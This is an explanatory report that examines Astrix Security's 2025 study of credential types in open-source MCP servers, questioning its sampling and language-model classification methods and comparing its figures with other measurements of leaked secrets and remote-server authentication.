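# Astrix Security's 2025 study of credentials in MCP servers

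## What did Astrix examine, and why do MCP servers need credentials?

On 15 October 2025, the identity-security company Astrix published *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study of which kinds of credentials open-source MCP servers use. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Many of these servers call other services, such as GitHub or a database, most of which require a valid key, password or token. Skverer reported that about 88% of the open-source servers require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. A static credential is a fixed secret that works until it expires or someone revokes it. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give software limited access through tokens, without sharing a password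 or key.

Tal Skverer, then the head of Astrix's research team, says the concern behind the study began when the protocol launched. The team found nothing in the original specification about where servers should keep their credentials. Nearly all the first sample servers used what Skverer considers the worst credentials available: personal access tokens for GitHub and GitLab (secrets that a user creates so that software can act with some or all of that user's access), or a plain username and password for a Postgres database. The official examples later improved, but Skverer says thousands of developers had already copied the pattern. He may well be right, though the study counted credentials and did not trace where developers got their habits. Many services accept only a key, which could also explain why developers use keys.

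Astrix sells products for the problem it reported. It specializes in "non-human identities", the accounts, keys and tokens used by software rather than people. Skverer's post ends with a pitch for the company's Agent Control Plane, which gives AI agents narrow, short-lived credentials. Katz's press release from the same day, *Astrix Researchers Uncover Credential Risk in the Majority of MCP Servers* (2025), promoted the same product. The company's software also keeps an inventory of the AI agents and MCP servers that a customer runs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Astrix Security to strengthen AI agent discovery and governance* (2026). This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and Skverer included several doubts about the study's method that a pure sales document would have left out. But it is a reason to separate the study's counts from the company's descriptions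 of the risk. For example, Skverer told the press that credential handling in MCP servers was "a ticking time bomb", which can't be established by counting credential types.

Cisco, the networking company, has since bought Astrix. It announced the deal on 4 May 2026 without disclosing the terms. Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* described the purchase as already complete, but Astrix's founders, Jackson and Gour (2026), wrote that day in *A New Chapter* only of Cisco's intent to acquire the company. In its results of 12 August, Cisco (2026) listed Astrix among the acquisitions it completed in the quarter that ended on 25 July. According to CRN's *Cisco To Acquire Astrix To Boost Identity Security For AI Agents*, Astrix's earlier investors included Anthropic, the company that released MCP.

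### One request, step by step

Suppose a user wants an AI application to summarise an issue in a private GitHub repository. Some setup comes first. The user creates a personal access token on GitHub's website, chooses what it may do, and adds an entry for GitHub's MCP server to the application's configuration file. In the README for that server, GitHub (2026) explains which settings the entry needs. With an invented path and a dummy token, it could look like this:

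```json
"github": {
  "env": { "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN": "dummy-token-123" },
  "command": "/home/ana/bin/github-mcp-server",
  "args": ["stdio"]
}
```

The application reads this entry and starts the program named under `command` on the user's machine. It passes the token to the program as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The application and the server then exchange messages over standard input and output (stdio), which makes this a local server.

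When the user asks about the issue, the language model picks the `issue_read` tool from the server's list. The MCP client, the part of the application that connects to the server, sends the call. The server turns the call into an ordinary request to GitHub and attaches the token. GitHub looks up the account and permissions behind the token and either returns the issue or refuses the request. If GitHub returns the issue, the server passes the issue's text back to the application, and the model writes its summary.

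The model can use any access the token grants without needing to see the token itself. If the user created a token with write access to every repository, a server they installed to read issues can also change code, and GitHub can't detect that the user meant to grant less. GitHub therefore advises users to enable only the permissions they are comfortable granting to their AI tools.

Some applications prompt the user for the token, and others let the configuration file refer to a variable that the user has set elsewhere, so the token does not always have to be in the file as plain text. GitHub notes that some applications, including Windsurf, do require the token itself in the file. Katz's press release called all of this "hard-coded credentials". Programmers usually use that term for secrets written into a program's source code, which are therefore included in every copy of the program. The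 GitHub server's code contains no secret, and each user supplies their own token.

Some servers need no credentials. Skverer's examples are servers that read local files or control a web browser, which run with the permissions of the user who started them.

### Two checks that people confuse

A chain like this can include two separate checks. The MCP client may have to prove to the MCP server that it is allowed to use the server. The MCP server may also have to prove to the upstream service (the service it calls to do its work) that it is allowed to access the data.

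With the local GitHub server, the first check does not happen because the application started the server as its own subprocess, and there is no unknown party to keep out. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* compares this arrangement to piping a request into curl, a command-line program for fetching web addresses.

MCP's authorisation rules are meant for remote servers, which clients reach over the network by HTTP. The server rejects any request without a token and directs the client to an authorisation server, where the user signs in and consents to what the client wants to do. The client then receives an access token and attaches it to each later request. The MCP server must check that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for that server. A few remote servers don't require authorisation. Stack Overflow mentions Context7, which only provides read-only documentation and lets anyone connect.

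The second check is needed however the client connects, and the MCP specification does not prescribe a method for it. The server can use a password, an API key or an OAuth token, depending on what the upstream service accepts. The specification forbids the server from forwarding the client's token. The server can instead exchange that token at an authorisation server for a new one issued for the upstream service, or it can hold an API key. A remote server can therefore require OAuth from every client and still use a single static key for the upstream service.

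Astrix asked mainly about the second check. Skverer wanted to know how many servers need credentials to operate, what types they use and how users supply them. The answers came from README files, the introductory pages that developers write for users, and developers have no particular reason to separate the two checks there. GitHub's server, for example, could reasonably be classified under either OAuth or personal access tokens. Its README offers both options for the remote version, with the token sent in a header, and gives instructions for a personal access token for the local version. Many entries in its list of tools include the phrase "Required OAuth Scopes", although the list also applies to people who run the server with a personal access token.

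### Static credentials and OAuth compared

| | Static credential | OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The user creates a key on the service's website and copies it into a file or prompt | The user signs in through a browser and approves a request; an authorisation server sends the software a token |
| Limits | Whatever permissions the service attaches to the key, sometimes all of the user's access | The scopes (named permissions) that the user approved |
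| Expiry | Often none, unless the user or the service sets a date | Access tokens usually last minutes or hours; software can renew them with a refresh token |
| Revocation | Someone deletes the key, and every program that shares it stops working | The user withdraws one application's access, and the others carry on |

Skverer says another advantage of OAuth is that the grant normally creates a separate identity for the software, with its own client identifier, so an administrator can tell the software apart from the person who approved it. An API key often isn't directly tied to any identity.

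The table simplifies practice, in part because OAuth is not always available. Skverer concedes that some upstream services do not support it, which leaves developers of MCP servers for those services with no better option. The study has no way to separate these developers from those who could have used OAuth but didn't, so the 8.5% figure reflects both.

Personal access tokens also vary. GitHub issues an older "classic" kind with broad scopes and a newer "fine-grained" kind, for which the user can choose particular repositories, permissions and an expiry date. GitHub (2026) explained in January that its MCP server looks up a classic token's scopes at startup and hides the tools that the token cannot use. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and GitHub's API enforces the permissions. A remote server with OAuth can request further permissions from the user as needed. Astrix's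 categories count both kinds of token as "static", even though a fine-grained token that can read issues in one repository for thirty days would give a thief far less than a classic token with full access.

OAuth also uses a long-lived secret, the refresh token. An access token may expire within an hour, but the refresh token that renews it can last for months. Anyone who steals a usable refresh token can keep obtaining access until it expires or someone revokes it. Stack Overflow advises developers to store refresh tokens as securely as access tokens. Users can also approve far broader scopes than the job requires. OAuth makes it easy to limit the scope and duration of access, but the service and the user still have to set those limits.

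### How keys leak from files

The configuration file in the GitHub example is an obvious place for a thief to look. In April 2025, six months before Astrix's study, the security firm Trail of Bits described this danger in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, which reported long-term keys in plain text across a range of MCP software, including the official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps.

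Trail of Bits found that on macOS, Anthropic's Claude Desktop kept its configuration in a file that every account on the machine could read. Malware could find the file by searching the standard locations, a flaw in an unrelated program could expose it, or a backup tool could copy it to badly configured cloud storage. Tighter permissions would have helped against other users of a shared computer, but not against malware running under the victim's own account. Trail of Bits therefore preferred the encrypted credential stores that Windows and macOS provide, even to a file that only its owner can read.

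Some users typed their keys into the chat instead and relied on the model to pass them on. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors, saved conversation logs, including these keys, in files that any account could read. A community-made server for the design tool Figma also accepted its token through a tool call, then wrote it to a file that other users could read and, under some system settings, alter. An attacker who could alter the file could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim would then unknowingly save confidential designs there.

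These observations describe particular software in the spring of 2025, and the developers may have fixed any of it since. The underlying practice continued at least until June 2026, when GitHub still told users of the local server, in its README, to keep the token in an environment variable or a `.env` file. It also sensibly advised them to restrict the file's permissions, keep it out of version control, replace tokens periodically and use a different one for each project.

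GitHub was following the protocol here. Under *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that covers access, servers that use HTTP should follow the OAuth procedure if they support authorisation. Servers that use stdio should instead "retrieve credentials from the environment". Model Context Protocol (2026) kept this rule in the version it released on 28 July 2026, which tightened several details of how clients authenticate to remote servers. The draft on its website still had the same wording at the end of October.

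A developer whose local server reads an API key from the environment, as most of the servers with API keys in Astrix's study did, is following the specification's recommendation. The rule excludes local servers only from MCP's own procedure between client and server, so a local server can still run an OAuth sign-in with GitHub or any other upstream service. The environment variable can also hold a token that expires in an hour instead of a permanent key.

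## How did Astrix reach its figures, and what do they show?

No complete list of MCP servers existed in 2025, so Skverer's team at Astrix searched GitHub for them. The team downloaded the README files of 5,205 repositories (project folders of code and documents) and had a language model sort them into preset categories. The team did not analyse the servers' code, and Skverer reports no check of the model's answers against human labels.

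### Searching GitHub

Programs have to search GitHub through its search API, which returns at most 1,000 results per search, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*. Skverer adds that a repository search covers only the owner, name, description and README, and that MCP servers have no common tag to search for.

The team got around the cap by running many narrow searches and combining the results. It restricted some searches to one programming language, since a search for Python projects can return 1,000 results and the same search for TypeScript another 1,000. It searched for long, distinctive strings, such as `claude_desktop_config.json`, the name of Claude Desktop's configuration file, and `using ModelContextProtocol.Server`, a line that loads the MCP software kit in the language C#. It also sorted results by stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so that the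 first 1,000 would contain more working servers and fewer tutorials.

Skverer acknowledges that sorting by stars skewed the sample towards popular projects. The skew may not affect the whole sample, because GitHub can't sort code searches by stars. If the team searched code for the C# line, those results came in some other order.

The search for Claude Desktop's configuration file may have skewed the sample towards servers that take a static key from an environment variable. Developers usually mention that file when they explain how to install a local server, often with a key in its `env` block, as in the GitHub example above. The effect on the percentages depends on how many of the 5,205 repositories came from this search. Skverer doesn't report that number or discuss the possible skew.

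### Sorting the README files

Astrix prompted the model to determine whether each README belonged to a real MCP server or to something else, such as a sample or a fork (a copy of another project). The model also had to identify the types of credentials the server used, how the server received them, and what features and tools it offered. It could classify credentials as API key, access token (including personal access tokens), OAuth or "Unknown", and it gave a confidence score for each analysis.

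A README is a reasonable source for this information, since developers who want others to run their server have to explain what key it needs. But a README can be out of date, or mention a key that only an optional feature needs. It also can't show whether users keep their keys in a plain text file or a secrets vault.

Skverer doesn't name the model, give the prompt or report the confidence scores. The lack of an accuracy check is a bigger problem, because researchers who sort MCP repositories automatically have found quite different error rates. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used GPT-5 to sort repositories by type, and it got 65 of 68 hand-labelled repositories right (95.6%). But they gave GPT-5 relevant code as well as the README, and telling an application from a server is probably easier than identifying a credential.

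For *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini (2026) used scripts to look for evidence of MCP in each project's files. Two of them reviewed 170 repositories by hand and judged 83% to be genuine MCP projects. Some of the false matches used "MCP" to mean something else, such as the Minecraft Coder Pack. Astrix's model could have done better or worse than either of these methods.

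### What the model found

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| README mentions credentials | 88% | All servers |
| API key or access token | About 53% | All servers |
| OAuth | About 8.5% | All servers |
| Credentials of unknown type | 26.4% | All servers |
| API key comes simply from an environment variable or configuration file | 79% | Servers that use API keys |

Skverer's headline is that 88% of servers "require" credentials, but he writes below it that they "mentioned" them. These are different because a README can mention a credential that the server doesn't need. Skverer also thinks the model's answers to this yes-or-no question were probably inaccurate.

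He describes the 53% as long-lived secrets that their owners rarely replace. That is a fair description of many API keys, but the study didn't measure it. The model recorded the type of credential, and a README rarely shows when a user's key expires or when they last changed it.

The 79% figure needs the most care because Astrix words it in several ways. In the summary, Skverer writes that 79% of API keys "are passed via simple environment variables", but a heading further down gives the figure as the share of MCP servers that store API keys that way. The listing for a webinar that Skverer gave with a colleague has "79% pass keys via simple environment variables", which a reader could easily take as a share of all 5,200 servers. The model was also unreliable at telling environment variables from configuration files, since configuration files often just set the variables. The team therefore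 used a simpler distinction, between servers that only accept keys in one of these two ways and servers that support a more advanced method.

The 79% appears to be a share of the servers with API keys, which are only part of the 53%. Even if all of the 53% used API keys, the servers that get them this way would make up 42% of the total (0.79 × 0.53). The true figure is lower because some of the 53% use access tokens.

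Astrix also tried and failed to count the sensitive tools, such as those that change data instead of only reading it. A tool's sensitivity depends on the request it finally sends to the upstream service, which the description in a README often doesn't reveal. A tool called `run_query` might only read a table, or it might be able to delete one. Skverer concluded that such a count would require analyzing code and left it to future research. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much damage a thief could do with the credentials it counted.

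### How many servers the percentages describe

Astrix promoted the study as an analysis of more than 5,200 MCP servers. But Skverer reports that 30% of the repositories the team downloaded did not contain real servers. Taking 30% off 5,205 leaves about 3,640.

His other figures give a similar number. He estimates that GitHub holds 20,000 MCP servers and that the study collected about 19% of them, which would be 3,800. The full 5,205 would have been 26%. A 30% drop from 5,205 would leave about 160 fewer servers than 3,800, probably because of rounding. A drop to 3,800 is 27%, which someone might well round to 30%.

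Skverer doesn't state the base of his percentages. They probably describe roughly 3,640 to 3,800 servers, since he calls them shares of servers and the model had already separated the real servers from the rest. If the base was the lower figure, about 1,930 servers used static credentials, 310 used OAuth and 960 were unknown.

A drop of this size is not unusual. Toeppe and colleagues cut 3,238 repositories to 2,297, a drop of 29%, although they also removed inactive projects and kept MCP clients as well as servers.

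### From 50,000 search results to 20,000 servers

GitHub reports the total number of matches for a search even though it returns only the first 1,000. From these totals, Skverer estimated that about 50,000 repositories were related to MCP. If 30% of them weren't real servers, as in the sample, 35,000 would remain. He thought this was too high because the sample favoured starred projects, and obscure ones are less likely to be real servers. He settled on about 20,000 servers.

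Skverer didn't use a formula to get from 35,000 to 20,000, and he says openly that he is estimating. If 3,640 of the 20,000 servers were in the sample, the other 16,360 must be among the roughly 44,800 repositories that the team didn't download. For the estimate to be right, about 37% of those repositories would have to be real servers, compared with 70% of the sample. That's plausible, but the team had no way to draw a random sample and test it.

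The starting figure of 50,000 is uncertain too. GitHub warns that a search can time out and return incomplete results, and that each query covers at most 4,000 repositories that match its filters. If that limit also applies to the totals, Skverer must have added up the totals from many searches, and may have counted a repository once for each search it matched.

Skverer noted that 20,000 was close to the roughly 17,000 servers listed in unofficial marketplaces, and took this to mean that the marketplaces had indexed nearly every server. Without a firmer estimate, the match could be a coincidence. Later counts don't settle the matter. For *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) had collected 78,302 candidate projects by June 2026, but they searched many more places than Astrix had, eight months later. They also warn that their count includes false matches and doesn't measure the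 whole population.

### What the unknown servers could change

The model failed to identify credentials for more than a quarter of the servers. Skverer says some of these servers may need no credentials and only mention them in passing, but he doesn't think this explains the whole group. He suspects the model had difficulty recognising credential types.

The three shares for credential types add up to 87.9% (53 + 8.5 + 26.4), close to the 88% of servers that mention credentials. They therefore appear to be shares of all servers, including the 12% that mention none. The match also suggests that the model put each server into only one category, because counting servers twice would have pushed the sum above 88%. If so, the model had to choose one category for servers like GitHub's that fit more than one. The calculations below assume that the categories don't overlap.

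| | Static | OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 53% | 8.5% |
| Only servers whose type the model identified | 86% | 14% |
| If every unknown server used OAuth | 53% | 34.9% |
| If every unknown server used static credentials | 79.4% | 8.5% |

Static credentials are more common than OAuth in every row. Even if all the unknown servers used OAuth, static credentials would still be about one and a half times as common. But the OAuth share could be anywhere from 8.5% to 34.9%, assuming the model made no mistakes with the servers it identified.

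Both extremes are unlikely, and there is some evidence about what the unknown group contains. The model had no category for passwords, although the early Postgres server that Skverer criticised used a password. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 87 official servers and found that 21 of them, or 24%, didn't fit under API key, bearer token (a token sent with each request) or OAuth. Eleven needed a combination, such as a key and a secret. Nine used something else, such as the login for a cloud provider, and one used a basic username and password.

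If Astrix's unknown servers are similar, many of them use fixed secrets and the true static share is above 53%. But some could be OAuth servers. Mastouri and colleagues' combinations include a client ID with a client secret, which software often uses to identify itself in OAuth. If a README listed only those two settings, a model might not have recognised that the server used OAuth.

### Does a 19% sample keep the error small?

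Skverer argues that because the study covered about 19% of all servers, its error should be relatively small and its results should closely reflect reality. He is right about random error, the variation that comes from drawing one sample and not another. For a random sample of 3,640 servers, the usual 95% margin on the OAuth share would be:

1.96 × √(0.085 × 0.915 / 3,640) ≈ 0.009

The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 7.6% to 9.4%. The share of servers sampled, 19%, has little effect on this margin. Adjusting for it only reduces the margin to 0.8 points, and 3,640 servers drawn at random from a million would give nearly the same precision as 3,640 from 20,000.

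The formula assumes that every server had the same chance of selection, which was not true here. A larger sample chosen the same way would have had the same biases.

Skverer believes that the preference for starred projects makes the results understate the problem, presumably because popular servers should be better built than obscure ones. Popular servers may be more likely to use OAuth, which takes more work to support than an API key. If so, fewer than 8.5% of all open-source servers use it. But stars are a weak guide to security in general. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, where the median server had one star, and found almost no correlation between stars and the number of security problems. Kraishan didn't compare credential types, so whether the preference for starred projects raised or lowered Astrix's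 OAuth figure is still a guess.

Sorting by stars may make the sample more representative of the servers people use. Borges and Valente surveyed 791 developers for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) and found that three in four consider a project's stars before using or contributing to it. But Astrix counted every repository once, however many users it had. Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues found in a policy brief on 2,874 MCP servers that the ten most popular held 45.7% of all stars. If ten servers in Astrix's sample switched from API keys to OAuth, the OAuth share would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points, even if those ten served nearly half of all users.

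Astrix studied only open-source projects, which leaves out closed services that companies host themselves. Its OAuth share is therefore probably lower than the share across MCP as a whole. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports OAuth on about 30% of live remote servers, but that figure is about how clients log in to the servers, which was not Astrix's main question.

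Misclassification could move the figures in either direction by much more than 0.9 points. If the model correctly labelled every OAuth server but also gave that label to 3% of the others, perhaps because their README files mention OAuth scopes, the true share of OAuth servers would be about 5.7%. If it never applied the label wrongly but identified only six in ten OAuth servers, the true share would be about 14%.

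Such errors do happen, especially with rare categories. Kraishan's scanner, which matched patterns in code and did not use a language model, flagged 0.69% of servers for handling secrets insecurely. Kraishan checked 42 of the flagged cases by hand, found that only 16 were real, and cut the estimate to 0.26%. Astrix could have run a similar check by reading the about 310 README files that its model labelled as OAuth, and a random sample of the others to see how many the model had missed.

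## Do other measurements of MCP servers agree?

Nobody appears to have repeated Astrix's count, so its 53% and 8.5% can't be compared directly with another figure. Researchers have measured related things, mainly the keys people leak through MCP configuration files and the logins remote servers require from their clients. Most of these results are compatible with Astrix's, but they are easy to misread because they use similar names for different things.

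### Needing, storing and publishing a key

The local GitHub server needs a token. Its user may store that token in a configuration file, where malware could read it. If the user uploads the file to a public repository, anyone can copy the token. Astrix counted servers whose README files mention a credential, so its figures don't measure where users keep their credentials or how many they publish.

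*Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, comes closest to measuring how credentials are stored. They collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 (48%) recommend putting secrets in a `.env` file, a plain text file of environment variables. The 48% would include a server even if all its users ignored this advice and used an encrypted store. Oliveira and Fiser also didn't sort the secrets by type, so their data can't confirm Astrix's split between static credentials and OAuth. Their figure is consistent with Astrix's ceiling of 42% for servers that take an API key simply from an environment variable or configuration file. Trend Micro's share could well be higher because it includes passwords and other secrets.

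GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) is the main source on published keys. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, searched public GitHub and found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files. It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. Some of the rest may also work, because GitGuardian has no automatic test for many kinds of secret.

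Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets, and connection strings for PostgreSQL databases made up 14%. Keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, three services for searching or collecting web pages, each made up 11% to 12%. A thief could use a search key to run up its owner's bill. A connection string is usually worse to lose, because it often contains a username and password and can give access to a whole database.

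All five are static credentials, but this doesn't support Astrix's 53%, because an OAuth access token published by mistake would probably have expired before GitGuardian tested it. The 24,008 secrets can't be converted into a share of servers either, because one configuration file can hold keys for ten servers, and a thousand users of one popular server can each publish a key. For comparison, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, more than a thousand times the 24,008.

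Skverer asserted without measuring that owners rarely replace static credentials, and GitGuardian has evidence for this. It retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. These secrets come from public GitHub as a whole, and people who publish a key may be less careful than most. Still, if most owners don't replace a key even after publishing it, they probably rarely replace their other keys.

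Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found a much smaller leak. They ran a secret scanner over 5,659 example configurations that developers had posted for their servers on mcp.so, a website that lists MCP servers. The scan found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. The site offers developers a template for GitHub's server, with a space for a GitHub token, and some developers misunderstood it and pasted in their own tokens, even for servers that had nothing to do with GitHub. A thief could use such a token to change the developer's repositories and plant malicious instructions in a harmless server.

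### Claims the study does not support

The claim in Katz's press release that "the majority of MCP servers rely on hard-coded credentials" is not a finding of the study. Skverer lists hard-coding, configuration files and environment variables as separate ways a server might receive a credential, and he gives no figure for hard-coding. The press release also repeats his figure of 79% for API keys passed through environment variables, which developers commonly use to keep secrets out of their code.

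Kraishan's scan of the official registry is a rough test of the claim in its usual sense, which is that the secret is in the program's own code. The corrected rate of 0.26% for insecure handling of secrets comes to about 38 servers. Kraishan found a few credentials that looked live and reported them to the hosting platform and the services that issued them. The scanner read at most 40 files from each repository and used only three patterns for this problem, so it probably missed some cases, but the press release could be right only if the scanner missed nearly all of them.

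Some security companies use "hard-coded" more loosely, for any secret in a plain text file. Oliveira and Fiser use it for keys in JSON configuration files, and GitGuardian does the same. The press release is easier to defend under this definition, but Astrix still didn't show that most servers hard-code secrets. It measured storage only for API keys, so its data could show this for at most 42% of servers.

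A guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrongly credits Astrix's study with findings about transport security (how servers protect data as it crosses the network) and input validation (whether they check the data they receive). Skverer reports nothing on either subject. He could hardly have measured input validation, because that requires reading a server's code or testing it, and his team did neither. A reader who relies on the guide would think Astrix had examined the security of MCP servers in general, when it had only classified their credentials.

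*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying AI agents' logins to secure hardware, contains a milder error. It describes the study as an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, but 5,205 is the number of repositories. The error is understandable, since Astrix makes the same mistake in its own publicity.

### How remote servers check their clients

Researchers studying live remote servers have mostly looked at how clients log in to the MCP server, whereas Astrix looked mainly at how the server logs in to upstream services. The two sets of figures can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other.

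The largest of these studies is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Zhou and colleagues. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines and services on the internet, and collected 28,715 addresses that showed signs of MCP. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered like MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key.

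Among the servers that check their clients at all, OAuth's share is:

2,428 / (2,428 + 2,312) ≈ 0.51

OAuth's lead is too small to rely on. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 servers and found one false positive, a service that resembled an MCP server but offered no valid tools. This review checked whether the servers were real, but not whether the team had identified their logins correctly. Zhou and colleagues later looked more closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers and removed 387 as duplicates and 32 because they required no authentication. Removing these 419 from the OAuth group would lower its share to about 46%. The other groups probably contain duplicates too, so the corrected share could be above or below half.

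The search may also have missed many protected servers. Zhou and colleagues note that FOFA and Shodan can miss servers behind content delivery networks, which pass traffic between users and the server. They also kept an address only if it returned a valid MCP-style reply. If they applied that rule strictly, they would have excluded any server that rejected unauthenticated requests with an ordinary web error. Both problems would make OAuth look rarer than it is.

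Most of the open servers that the team sampled from the 40.55% without authentication were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 (68%) also used OAuth to reach an outside service. If that share held for all 2,428 OAuth servers, about 21% of the live servers would use OAuth this way, more than twice Astrix's 8.5%. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because the 119 were what remained after the team set aside hundreds of servers it couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls.

 

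### Why one study found little OAuth and another found it almost everywhere

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered candidates from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 remote servers and tested 414 of them in full. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla later wrongly calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", though some of the 380 require a static token or API key. Padilla reports the number of fully open servers for only one run, in which 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone use their tools. Adding Zhou and colleagues' open servers to those with static credentials gives 69.55% without OAuth, the figure comparable to Padilla's 91.8%.

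*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports nearly the reverse, with OAuth on 94.6% of servers on commercial hosting platforms. Sohail tried 179 endpoints (network addresses of servers), 29 from the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers. Only 76 were reachable, including 56 on Smithery, the only commercial platform in the calculation. Of those 56, 53 used OAuth and the other three failed to connect.

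Those 53 servers returned the web's standard codes for "not logged in" or "not allowed", which don't identify the type of login. Sohail inferred that the servers used OAuth because Smithery puts every server it hosts behind a shared gateway that requires it. All 53 results therefore reflect one company's policy. Of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry, ten required some form of authentication, seven were open and three failed.

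Padilla's selection had the opposite bias. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the opening exchange with a client that had no credentials, and did not test servers that returned an authentication error. Since a protected server should reject requests without a token, this method excluded many of the servers most likely to use OAuth. The 34 OAuth servers that remained presumably let clients connect without credentials and requested a login later. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ from those tested and that the size of this bias is unknown.

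Padilla's rule would exclude all 63 of Sohail's servers that demanded authentication. Only the seven open ones would remain, and the share without OAuth would be 100%. Selection alone could therefore explain the whole gap between the two studies, though neither author published enough to rule out other causes. Zhou and colleagues included both open and protected servers, so their 30% is a better estimate for remote servers in general than Padilla's or Sohail's figure.

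### Has OAuth use changed since Astrix's count?

| Study | Population | Date of data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Open-source servers on GitHub | Published October 2025 | Language model sorted README files | 53% static, 8.5% OAuth |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 19,402 servers' source code | Not stated | Review of code and documentation | 48% recommend a `.env` file |
| GitGuardian | MCP-related files on public GitHub | Published March 2026 | Secret scanning | 24,008 secrets, 2,117 valid |
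| Li and Gao | 5,659 configurations on mcp.so | June–July 2025 | Secret scanning | 9 GitHub tokens, 5 valid |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Published May 2026 | Internet search engines, then a test connection | 40.55% open, 30.45% OAuth, 29.00% static |
| Padilla | 414 remote servers that accepted a connection without credentials | July 2026 | Live testing | 91.8% without OAuth |
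| Sohail | 56 reachable servers on Smithery | Given as June 2025 | Test connection | 94.6% demanded a login |

In order of these dates, the OAuth shares are 94.6%, 8.5%, 30.45% and 8.2%. These figures don't show a trend, because they come from different populations and only Astrix's is mainly about upstream services. Padilla's 8.2% is close to Astrix's 8.5% by coincidence.

Some of the dates are also uncertain. Sohail dates the data to June 2025 and describes the 29 endpoints as every remote server in the official registry. But Kraishan found no record in that registry from before September 2025, and by August 2026 the registry listed 21,643 servers. Zhou and colleagues don't say when they scanned, but one of the flaws they reported has a 2025 identifier, which suggests at least part of their work took place that year.

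Even two counts by the same method can differ widely. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. A change in the OAuth share between two such scans could reflect only which servers were online at the time.

In November 2026, *Agent Authenticator* still relied on Astrix's 2025 percentages, as one would expect if no newer count existed. The study would be fairly easy to repeat because GitHub keeps old versions of files. A researcher could use the same model to sort the same repositories' README files from October 2025 and from today, and see how many servers had changed.

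## What has been done about static credentials in MCP servers?

Astrix released an open-source program called the MCP Secret Wrapper on the day it published the study. The program lets users move a server's secret from the configuration file to a secrets vault without changing the server's code. A secrets vault is a service that stores secrets centrally and releases them to authorised programs.

### The MCP Secret Wrapper

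Pkg Stats' *@astrixsecurity/mcp-secret-wrapper*, a page about the software package, reproduces Astrix's instructions. Adapted to the local GitHub server described earlier, with dummy values, the new entry could look like this:

```json
"github": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": [
    "-y", "@astrixsecurity/mcp-secret-wrapper@0.0.2",
    "--vault-type=aws",
    "GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN=arn:aws:secretsmanager:eu-west-1:000011112222:secret:ana-github-XyZ123",
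    "--",
    "/home/ana/bin/github-mcp-server", "stdio"
  ],
  "env": {
    "VAULT_TYPE": "aws",
    "VAULT_PROFILE": "ana-mcp",
    "VAULT_REGION": "eu-west-1"
  }
}
```

The value beginning with `arn` is the secret's address in AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault. The AI application now starts the wrapper instead of GitHub's server. The wrapper logs in to AWS with the named profile and fetches the token. It then runs the command after the `--` with the token as an environment variable, so GitHub's server receives the token as it did before.

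A user who uploads this file to a public repository by mistake reveals an address but no token, which would prevent the kind of leak GitGuardian counted. An administrator can also replace a shared key once, in the vault, instead of on every machine.

The claim in Astrix's instructions that "no secrets are present on the local machine" is too strong, though. The token is in the server's environment while the server runs, and malware under the same user account can often read it there. The malware could also request the token from the vault, because the machine needs AWS credentials to run the wrapper. AWS's command-line tools can keep long-term keys in a plain text file, and a user who relies on such a file has replaced one exposed key with another that may give access to more secrets. Short-lived AWS logins avoid this, especially if the account can read only the secrets that its servers need.

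The token also remains as powerful and long-lived as before. Skverer admits this in the post that launched the tool, and suggests having the vault replace secrets automatically. That works only if the upstream service lets software create new keys. The wrapper also fetches the secret only at startup, so a running server will keep using the old key until someone restarts it.

Astrix's main figures would not change even if every user adopted the wrapper. The servers would still use static credentials (the 53%), and those with API keys would still read them from environment variables (the 79%). The wrapper improves how users store their keys, which the study didn't measure.

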